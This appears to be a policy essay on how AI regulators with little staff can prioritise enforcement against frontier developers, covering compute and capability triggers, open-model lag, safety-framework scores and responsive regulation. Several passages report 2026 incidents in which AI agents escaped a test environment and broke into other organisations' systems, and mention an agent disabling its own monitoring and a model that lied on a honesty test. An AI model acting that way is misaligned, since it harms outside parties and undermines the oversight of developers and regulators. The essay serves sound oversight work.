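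Updating the tests is essential. HumanEval, one of the suggested tests, consists of short programming problems, and once every leading model solves nearly all of them, the scores no longer show which model is best. A combined score can also hide a narrow danger, since a model that is average at mathematics might still contain an unusual amount of information about pathogens.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, therefore proposes pairing capability triggers with separate safety tests for risks such as cyber offence and biological weapons. It describes these tests as still in development.

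### Distance from the best model

Regulators could also rank models by how far they trail the leader. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend a basic level of outside audit, equal to the best current practice, for every developer of such systems. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they want auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

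This rule suits an office with a fixed number of staff because the list does not grow when every model improves. To apply it, officials need a common scale of ability and the date a model first reached each point on it. A new model that matches one a rival released five months earlier is five months behind.

The measured gap between developers depends on the scale used, and both leaders and followers can affect it. A leader that keeps its best model for internal use makes the frontier look less advanced than it is, so its rivals seem closer to it. A follower can make itself look further behind by submitting a weaker version for testing and releasing the stronger one later.

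A more basic weakness of a relative rule is that a model does not become safer when a better one appears. If a model can help a novice make a weapon in 2026, it will still be able to in 2028, when it may be well over a year behind the best models. By then most developers might have models that can do the same, but a regulator following the relative rule would be looking only at the newest models. Known dangers therefore need a fixed threshold, though the relative rule is useful for finding new dangers.

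### Number of users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how many people use a model (its reach), one of the criteria in Annex XIII. It focuses on risks that grow with use, such as a bias that affects millions of people when the model is popular.

Ranking models by number of users can give the opposite order from ranking them by capability. A chatbot with 100 million users might be two years behind the best models, while a research model with 500 users might be the first to design a working pathogen.

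User numbers are also easy to distort. A company might sell through resellers and report each as one business customer, or let people use its model without registering. No one can count the people who run a model on their own computers. CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* adds that using reach as a criterion could bring more providers under the law and require regulators to learn to monitor effects such as misinformation, which would be difficult for an office already short of staff.

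### How soon a ranking goes out of date

Whichever measure a regulator uses, its list of the most capable models has a short life. Open-weight models follow the leading closed models by months:

| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, best open model in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
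| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the lag between open and closed models using an index that combines many tests. Its average covers early 2026, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on a different index, and has found lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months since it began counting. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones. Open models look weaker on the secret tests, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests or because the answers to those tests ended up in the training data.

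Estimates of the lag can differ by months even for a single model, depending on the measure used. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which implies a lag of about seven months. On the index that gives the 9.8-month figure, it matched only the older Claude 3 Opus.

The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long regulators have to keep a new ability out of general circulation by acting against a leading developer. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the AI Office finds that a newly released closed model has a dangerous skill. If open models are four months behind, anyone may be able to download a comparable model by May, and if they are ten months behind, by November. Until then, the developer can limit who uses the skill by adding safeguards or restricting access. Afterwards, ordering the developer to do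 so may still correct its conduct, but people who want the skill can get it from an open model.

These are averages for general ability, and a particular skill may spread faster or slower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 report in which the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. Officials should therefore not assume that an open model is harmless because its overall score is some months old.

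A priority list would need revising about every three or four months to keep up. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating it every six months, which is longer than most of these lags, and California reviews its definitions annually, which is longer than all of them. The list should also include the leading developers of open-weight models. Even at the widest gap on record, they fall within the one-year definition of the frontier that Brundage and colleagues use, although enforcing the law against them raises problems of its own.

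### Compute first, tests second

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. Pistillo and colleagues say that compute is an imprecise indicator of how harmful a model may be, and want regulators to treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A model above the threshold would be tested to determine how much attention it deserves.

The two steps suit a small office because the first takes so little time. Suppose 30 models are above the line. If one official spends half a day on each, reading the notification and the published test scores, the first step will take three working weeks. The office can then give its specialists several weeks with each of the four or five models that look most capable or most unusual. If it began with full tests of all 30, many of the results would be out of date before it finished.

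The threshold will work as a first filter only if someone maintains it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study from the same Commission collection as Hobbhahn's, propose reviewing the threshold regularly and having developers give notice when they commit their resources to pre-training. No adjustment to the threshold will catch a well-distilled small model or a narrow biological one. For those, the office depends on designation, alerts from the scientific panel and staff who follow new releases below the threshold.

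A filter should also have a fairly low threshold, because reading about a harmless model wastes half a day, while missing a dangerous one could be far worse. In the EU, however, developers whose models cross the threshold for notifying the AI Office also take on costly duties, which explains the pressure to raise it. The Commission can save staff time without raising the threshold. It can keep a model within the scope of the law but give it the lowest priority once tests show that it is well behind the best models.

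California's officials would find the second step harder. They cannot demand access to a model, so they would have to rank developers largely on the test results the companies choose to publish.

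## The case for starting with developers that have the weakest safety records

Two developers with equally capable models can pose very different risks. One may test each model thoroughly and guard its weights well, while the other skips tests it promised in its own safety framework. A regulator that ranks developers by conduct would examine the careless developer first, because its behaviour is more worrying and it has more room to improve.

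Ranking developers by conduct also suits places where officials cannot test models themselves, such as California. The Attorney General's staff there can still read a company's published framework and check whether the company has followed it.

### From persuasion to penalties

Regulators in other industries have long debated when to persuade a company and when to punish it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that an agency that always punishes spends too much on litigation and makes well-meaning firms hostile, while one that only persuades lets firms that never intended to comply exploit it. They recommend starting with persuasion, escalating when a firm fails to respond, and relenting if it begins to cooperate.

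They draw the possible responses as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the peak, permanent revocation. The agency should rarely have to use the upper levels, but it needs to have them, because a firm has more reason to settle a problem in conversation when the agency could otherwise shut it down.

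The order that the European Commission has set for the AI Office, dialogue first and formal powers second, fits this pyramid. California has fewer levels:

| Level | EU AI Office | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Technical compliance dialogue | Informal contact |
| Formal questions | Request for information | Investigative subpoena |
| Inspection | Evaluation of the model | None in SB 53 |
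| Orders | Measures to reduce a risk | None in SB 53 |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Removal | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None in SB 53 |

EU rules for the upper levels of enforcement took effect on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how a provider must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings in proceedings that may end in a fine.

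Ayres and Braithwaite's argument implies that persuasion will work better for the EU's AI Office than for California, because the AI Office can impose much heavier sanctions if persuasion fails.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black criticised the pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They argued that an agency may have to go straight to the upper levels when a failure could be catastrophic, because waiting for a firm to ignore several requests would be too dangerous. Firms also break rules for reasons that tougher penalties will not fix, such as a lack of skill. Both points apply to frontier AI. A company that does not know how to test for loss of control will not learn how from a fine, and moving up the pyramid one level at a time could take longer than the few months in which a dangerous ability spreads to open models.

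The pyramid mainly helps a regulator decide how hard to press a firm it has already noticed, while risk-based regulation helps it decide where to look. Black and Baldwin describe risk-based regulation in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010) as directing resources to the firms and activities that most threaten the regulator's objectives. Officials typically score each firm on how much damage a failure would do and how likely one is, and the quality of the firm's management affects the likelihood score.

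Suppose an office scores each developer from 1 to 5 on how much damage its models could do and how likely that damage is, then multiplies the two scores. A developer with the most capable model (5 for damage) and average controls (3 for likelihood) gets 15. A developer with a modest model (2) and the worst controls in the industry (5) gets 10. An office that looked only at safety records would start with the second developer, even though its models might do little harm. Safety records are therefore better used to adjust a ranking based on capability.

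Black and Baldwin also warn against relying on such scores mechanically. They want regulators to consider firms' attitudes and culture, how different enforcement tools affect one another, and whether the regime is working.

### What regulators did in 2026

In the year's first big inquiry, New York's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The inquiry concerned possible harm to users, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. It had little to do with frontier safety duties.

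Officials opened inquiries into frontier safety over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve everything related to the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general joined the letter (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and the state issued its own subpoena on 20 August. The subpoena contained 16 requests and relied only on Alabama's consumer protection law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

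The EU first used its new powers in the same month, when the AI Office sent requests for information to AI developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, says only that they were sent that week.

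The safety requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered three topics:

- Security, including protection of computer systems and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- External evaluation, including how much access outside evaluators get and what the developer does with outside safety recommendations.
- Monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

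Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent every provider a request because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. This is an example of the lower part of the pyramid, where dialogue spares a company formal questions.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. These requests are the clearest case so far of an AI regulator choosing companies by their compliance record, although they concerned copyright, not severe risk.

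California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. On 30 September he called the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The next day he revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). His department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta says developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models, both in testing and after release (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Lawyers disagree about how far the frontier laws apply to testing.

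The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. On 1 October a senior FTC official told Reuters that its inquiry was the first formal US enforcement action over runaway AI agents, according to IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026). Alabama had issued its subpoena six weeks earlier, so this may be true only of federal action. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

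The AI Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting in Brussels on 9 October. The European Commission lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, if the panel approves an alert about a model by simple majority, the Commission can use it as grounds to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures.

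Virkkunen named recipients of the requests for the first time in an interview that Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October. She named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating the two American companies over their agents' break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. It is unclear whether the two companies received their binding requests in the August round or later.

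The known steps in these agent inquiries are demands for records, answers and testimony, all near the base of the pyramid. The inquiries followed incidents with identifiable victims, so a regulator that wants to act before anyone is harmed needs other signs of poor conduct.

### Warning signs before an incident

Missing documents are the easiest sign to find. An official can check in minutes whether a large developer has published a safety framework or a transparency report for a new model. A late incident report is also easy to spot if it gives the date the company discovered the problem. If a company never reports an incident, the regulator has to hear of it from someone else.

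A refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice is public too. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list.

Refusing to sign the Code is legal, because a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways. But it leaves the AI Office knowing less about how the company manages risk, so under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers that don't sign may receive more requests for information. Regulators can reasonably question these companies early, but refusal is weak evidence of bad practice. Meta may have refused because it objected to the Code's legal effects, and a company that signed may ignore its commitments.

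Employees and business customers can see things that documents and signatures do not show. An employee may know that managers cut a test short, and a company that builds on a developer's model may notice that the model's safeguards have stopped working. Regulators need to check such reports, because an employee may hold a grudge or a customer may be in a billing dispute. Several complaints about the same failure from people who do not know one another deserve much more weight than a single complaint.

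How a developer treats people who talk to outsiders can also help regulators judge its safety record. Duball reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact for the outside organisations reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and broke company rules. The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, but the AI Office can raise them as a specific case when it asks about external evaluation.

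### Scoring safety frameworks

Officials can also start from the work of outside analysts who have already compared developers' frameworks. In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings with equal weight:

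- Risk identification: how the company finds known and unknown risks and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards it will use and how it will check them.
- Governance: who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

Each framework received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

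| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
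| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor already does. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Measures against loss of control were also weak at every company, and most offered research plans rather than the safeguards a regulator would want.

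The scores measure only written promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong internal practice would score badly if its document was short, while one that ignored its own detailed document would score well. xAI illustrates the second problem. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, a week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

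Small differences in the table mean little. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered a wider range of evidence. SaferAI, which produced the study, disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

A regulator that worked up from the bottom of the table would start with Cohere, Naver and Magic, which few people would call the most dangerous developers. It would also miss every company without a framework. Six companies, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but had not done so when the study appeared. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise and had not published one either. A regulator should treat a missing framework as worse than a weak one, at least for a developer whose models are capable enough to pose a serious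 risk.

The table is more useful for deciding what to ask a developer than for deciding which developers to prioritise. For example, an official preparing to meet Google DeepMind could start with its 12% score for governance and ask who has the authority to stop a release.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

Comparing a company's conduct with its own framework is a more direct test than scoring the framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made such a comparison in September 2026 and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

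In May OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. According to Forlini, the company committed to assess each new model in all four categories, place it in a tier from one to three, and apply the safeguards for that tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

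OpenAI did publish assessments under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says this policy does not include an assessment of loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had brought to public attention.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

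That answer does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute is about what its transparency reports had to contain. If it never assigned them, it seems to have departed from its own framework, which is punishable under SB 53. Bonta's office, which is already investigating the company, could find out with a small request for the internal assessments of three models. If a court found one violation per release and imposed the maximum each time, OpenAI would pay $3 million.

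The Midas Project, a watchdog, had already alleged in February that OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards required by its rating of GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods. Gallagher, who draws on the project's tracking, notes that two outside analysts who examined the wording found it clear.

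The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight, and its allegations are not findings. They are still useful to a small office because they cite public documents that an official can check in a day. An ambiguous promise is also worth following up, since a regulator can ask the company to rewrite it before the next release.

### Whether openness attracts investigation

The main objection to ranking developers by conduct is that regulators mostly see what developers reveal. A company that looks hard for failures and reports them will build up a long record of problems, while one that does not look or does not report will appear clean. If regulators then investigate the company with the long record, other developers will learn to disclose less.

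The events of 2026 partly support this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the EU and FTC inquiries, had the two highest-scoring frameworks in the December 2025 study. They also disclosed the incidents that led to the inquiries, and Bonta took a closer interest in both companies after they issued safety warnings. Virkkunen told interviewers that such warnings might be marketing, and that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A cautious executive could conclude from this that it is better not to issue warnings.

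But openness is not the only possible explanation. Both companies build some of the most capable agents, and those agents broke into systems belonging to organisations that could have disclosed the break-ins themselves. A regulator would probably have investigated whoever disclosed them. The objection is stronger for incidents with no outside victim, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring inside a laboratory, because the developer may be the only one who knows.

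The legal risk of concealing an incident depends on the size of the fine and the chance of discovery. Suppose that reporting an internal incident leads to an inquiry that costs a developer $2 million in legal work. If the developer hides the incident and the regulator finds out, it pays for the same inquiry plus the maximum fine. With California's $1 million fine, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above two in three. Under the EU's 3% limit, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above about one in 300. These figures leave out damage to reputation, and actual fines may be well below the maximum, but California seems to depend much more on whistleblowers than the EU does.

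Counting broken written promises creates a similar problem, because it favours companies that promise less. OpenAI's alleged violations, for example, were possible only because it had promised to assign risk tiers. Gallagher reports that Anthropic complied with SB 53 by publishing a separate compliance framework that is less comprehensive than its voluntary safety policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive, and scored that policy rather than the compliance framework.

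Strict promises can also discourage candour inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such capabilities could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure.

Regulators can make the problem worse through the questions they ask. Alabama's subpoena required OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, with no limit on dates. Investigators may want those names to find witnesses, but an engineer who expects to be named may decide not to put a concern in writing. Investigators could get most of the same information, and discourage candour less, by asking for the concerns and the company's responses with the names removed.

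Defenders of conduct-based enforcement can reply that questioning a company is different from punishing it. A company that reports a serious failure should expect questions, since the purpose of reporting is to let officials learn from it. It should also expect more lenient treatment than a company that hid the same failure. The pyramid allows for this by keeping cooperative firms near the base. The AI Office's decision to send no formal request to some developers in close dialogue is consistent with this approach. That leniency has limits, since OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents and still received formal requests. Those requests were reasonable if the documents left important questions open, but the Office could make them less likely to discourage candour by publishing what credit it gives for early and complete disclosure.

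The other remedy is to seek out developers that disclose nothing. The EU did this when it sent copyright requests to companies that had published nothing or ignored informal questions, and the same method would work for missing safety frameworks. An office could also pick some developers for inquiry at random. If it opens eight inquiries a year and fills two by drawing at random from six developers with no known problems, each of the six has a one in three chance of being chosen that year. Even a developer that reported nothing would then have to prepare for questions.

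## Documented harm or early warnings: what should trigger enforcement

The agent inquiries of 2026 began only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Officials could also act sooner, on early-warning evidence, meaning test results, near misses and expert judgement that suggest a harm could occur. This is a hard choice for a small office, because working on harms that may never happen leaves less time for people who have already been hurt. But some harms are so severe that acting only after the first one would be too late.

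### The case for waiting for documented harm

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), published days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, argued that "highly committal policy" needs strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Without that evidence, it warned, major legislation may do more harm than good. The paper was about new laws, but the same reasoning applies to enforcement. An order to withdraw a model is highly committal, because the developer may lose customers for good even if the order turns out to be a mistake. A letter with ten questions needs less evidence because it commits the regulator to very little.

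Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method for assessing open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which an official could apply to a gang that uses a model to trick hospital staff into revealing passwords:

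1. Specify the threat: who would use the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, since gangs already write such emails by hand.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and two-step logins.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, for example whether staff fall for the model's emails more often.
5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

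The method can stop an office from spending months on a model that only repeats what a search engine would find. *The California Report* also advises policymakers to centre their decisions on marginal risk.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline, has two weaknesses as a trigger for enforcement. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that gap does not show that the risk is low. Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. If officials compare each model with the one before it, ten releases could raise a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 5% to 15% with each adding only one percentage point. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, avoids this problem.

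In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero and more research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its likelihood depends on events that nobody can observe in advance. Of the AI risks they discuss, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative.

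Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

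The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that an intervention needs a stronger defence if it restricts activity before any harm has been shown, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. It gives the example of American controls on encryption software, a technology officials feared would help criminals. The government eventually rolled the controls back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

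An AI Office order withdrawing a model because of a test result would have the first feature. It would also have the second if the feared harm was a crime by a future user, but not the third, because the EU adopted the AI Act through its ordinary legislative process. A request for information has almost none of the three features, so the argument applies mainly to the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid.

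Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses. But an office that enforces duties on AI developers usually has no power over hospitals or DNA suppliers, so it cannot move its staff to that work.

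### Capture and the people already hurt

Some critics suspect that companies benefit from attention to extreme risks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) sets out their argument that talk of extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful, gives its executives a leading voice on regulation, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It also describes their concern that such talk lets a company call for regulation that most of its products would escape. *Regulating AI* (2026), which examines US state policy reports on AI, found that industry had disproportionate weight in the committees behind them. An enforcement office risks giving industry similar weight if it takes its list of concerns from developers' own risk reports.

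Evidence from federal policymaking is less worrying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. It found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling the information they receive. However, regulators of frontier AI get much of their evidence from developers' own tests, which the study did not cover.

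*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. It points out that many people worry about both, which strengthens the case for oversight now. It accepts that some distraction is possible when the discussion is very abstract and explicitly plays down current harm.

The argument about staff time holds regardless of anyone's motives. In New York's new enforcement unit, an investigator assigned to catastrophic risk is unavailable to work on scams. The conflict is much weaker at California's Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 gives the staff who read incident reports no authority over scams. Ignoring those reports would not help scam victims.

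### The case for acting on warnings

Governments face what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report* took up the dilemma from the first edition, which also said that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce a risk in time.

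When harms are frequent but limited, a regulator that waits for documented cases allows some damage but learns a lot. A hundred cases of fraud, for example, will show which safeguards failed. Waiting doesn't work for an engineered pandemic, or for the release of dangerous model weights that anyone can copy, because officials can't undo either one after learning from it.

The precautionary principle supports acting on early warnings. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version requires whoever promotes a technology to prove that it is safe. That version would block almost every frontier AI model, since no developer can prove that a general-purpose system will never cause a disaster. The Rio version requires only that the measures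 be cost-effective.

*The California Report* argues that policymakers can use theory, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive harm. But AI forecasting is less reliable than this comparison suggests. Physicists can calculate the energy a bomb releases, while no theory allows anyone to calculate what an AI agent will do in a new setting. Narayanan and Kapoor identify this gap, which means that AI warnings usually deserve less confidence than a physicist's prediction.

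Requiring documented harm before enforcement can also favour whoever controls the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and technology companies fund or carry out much of the research. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. A company that benefits from delay may still be right that the evidence is weak, but regulators should check whether it is withholding the evidence it says is missing.

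Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Weak evidence may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments obtain better evidence through them.

Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues as too vague, but the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also call for early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with monitoring of models in use. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements. None of these writers objects to an official asking a developer for its test results, but they would disagree about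 restricting a model because of those results.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects even the idea of a separate category of low-priority speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition of speculative risk partly supports that view. If more research could show whether a risk is real, then research is especially valuable. Astronomers took more measurements of the asteroid YR4 because they estimated a 2% chance that it would hit Earth. A regulator can do the equivalent by asking for documents and running tests.

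California politicians have already disagreed over whether to act before harm is documented. In 2024 eight of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to reject the AI safety bill SB 1047, calling the dangers behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, says its critics were wrong. The break-in vindicates warnings that agents could escape and attack outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could cause the mass deaths the bill was also meant to prevent.

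### How much a quiet record proves

The fact that a severe harm has not happened yet proves little about the risk if such harms are rare, though people who doubt the risk often cite it.

If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, the chance of three years without one is (1 − *p*)³. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out only those values of *p* that would make such a quiet period less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is

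*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

Three years without an incident are compatible with an annual risk of up to 63%. That does not make 63% likely, but someone who believes the risk is much lower needs a reason beyond those three years.

| Quiet years | Highest annual risk still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

It would take about 300 quiet years to bring the limit down to 1%. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Engineers gave warnings before the tenth launch, but the warnings were neglected, partly because the earlier launches had succeeded. By the same formula, nine successes are compatible with a failure risk of up to 28% per launch.

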